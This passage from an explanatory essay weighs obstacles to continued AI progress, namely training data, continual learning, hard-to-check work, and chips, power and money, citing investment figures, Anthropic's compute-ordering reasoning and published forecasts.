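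It is harder to predict whether people will pay. US investment in AI reached about $286 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The AI100 panel, quoted by Constantin, concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way". It found that spending on chips and data centers had surpassed earlier investment booms, but that the benefits didn't yet show up in economic statistics or companies' returns.

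Amodei explained the risk to Patel with Anthropic's figures. The company began 2026 with annualized revenue of about $10 billion, after growing roughly tenfold a year. Data centers take a year or two to build, so Anthropic had to decide how much compute to order for the end of 2027. Two more years of tenfold growth would raise annual revenue to $1 trillion, while two years of fivefold growth would raise it to only $250 billion. If Anthropic ordered $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue came to $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. He therefore ordered less than his technical forecast might have justified.

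He was cautious even though he thought powerful AI might be only a year or two away, because he didn't know how soon customers would pay for it. A forecast of the pace of progress that depends on ever larger computers assumes that investors will accept this risk every year. Agents also add to the cost. Udinmwen reports that some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 of AI a day, which would be up to $5.75 million each over 250 working days.

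Ingenuity helps less with getting power and permission to build than with the other three obstacles. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, and better chips do more computation per watt. But companies still need power stations and permission to build, and better software or designs can't replace either. In early November 2026, American voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Constantin. Companies can build elsewhere, though moving takes time and the best sites may already be in use.

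A shortage of compute could also make the other obstacles harder to overcome. Forethought notes that some new algorithms help only in larger training runs. If algorithms would improve half as fast without growth in compute, the feedback from AI to AI research would be half as strong. Forethought accepts that this weaker feedback could prevent an intelligence explosion, but it counts the problem as a limit on compute, not data.

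### The four obstacles compared

| Question | Training data | Continual learning | Work that is hard to check | Chips, power and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do researchers know the cause? | They know why text is scarce, but not fully why models need so much | Partly; new training can damage old skills | Largely; rewards are slow or unreliable | Yes |
| Can they measure partial progress? | Yes, by how much a model learns from a fixed set of data | Yes for memory, but only slowly for skill at a job | With difficulty, because people must judge the results | Yes |
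| Does a remedy work at small scale? | Yes, in games and with purchased data | Partly, with some forgetting | Partly, through human judges and carry-over from checkable tasks | Yes; more efficient chips and algorithms are already in use |
| Can they bound the effort? | For collecting data on one job, but not for finding a better way to learn | For longer contexts, but not for lasting learning | No | Roughly, for a run of a given size |
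| Is there a way around? | Yes, through reinforcement learning and synthetic data | Often, through written records and long contexts | Sometimes, by leaving the judgment to people | Partly, through efficiency |

The first three obstacles may share a remedy. A model that learned as much from each example as a person does would need less text, could learn a job from a few months of experience, and would need fewer judgments from experts. A shared remedy would make it more likely that researchers will overcome all three by a given date, but also that they will overcome none. The ways to work around these obstacles are more varied, which is one reason a forecast of continued progress is safer than a forecast that AI will soon do every job.

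A table of obstacles cannot include those that nobody has noticed. The International AI Safety Report 2026 considers it plausible that progress will slow by 2030, for example because of shortages of data or energy, that it will continue at its present rate, or that it will accelerate sharply if AI begins to speed up its own development. The AI100 panel pointed out that few people had predicted the AI of 2026 even five years earlier. Smith reports that the panel expected the next five years to be just as surprising if the pace continued.
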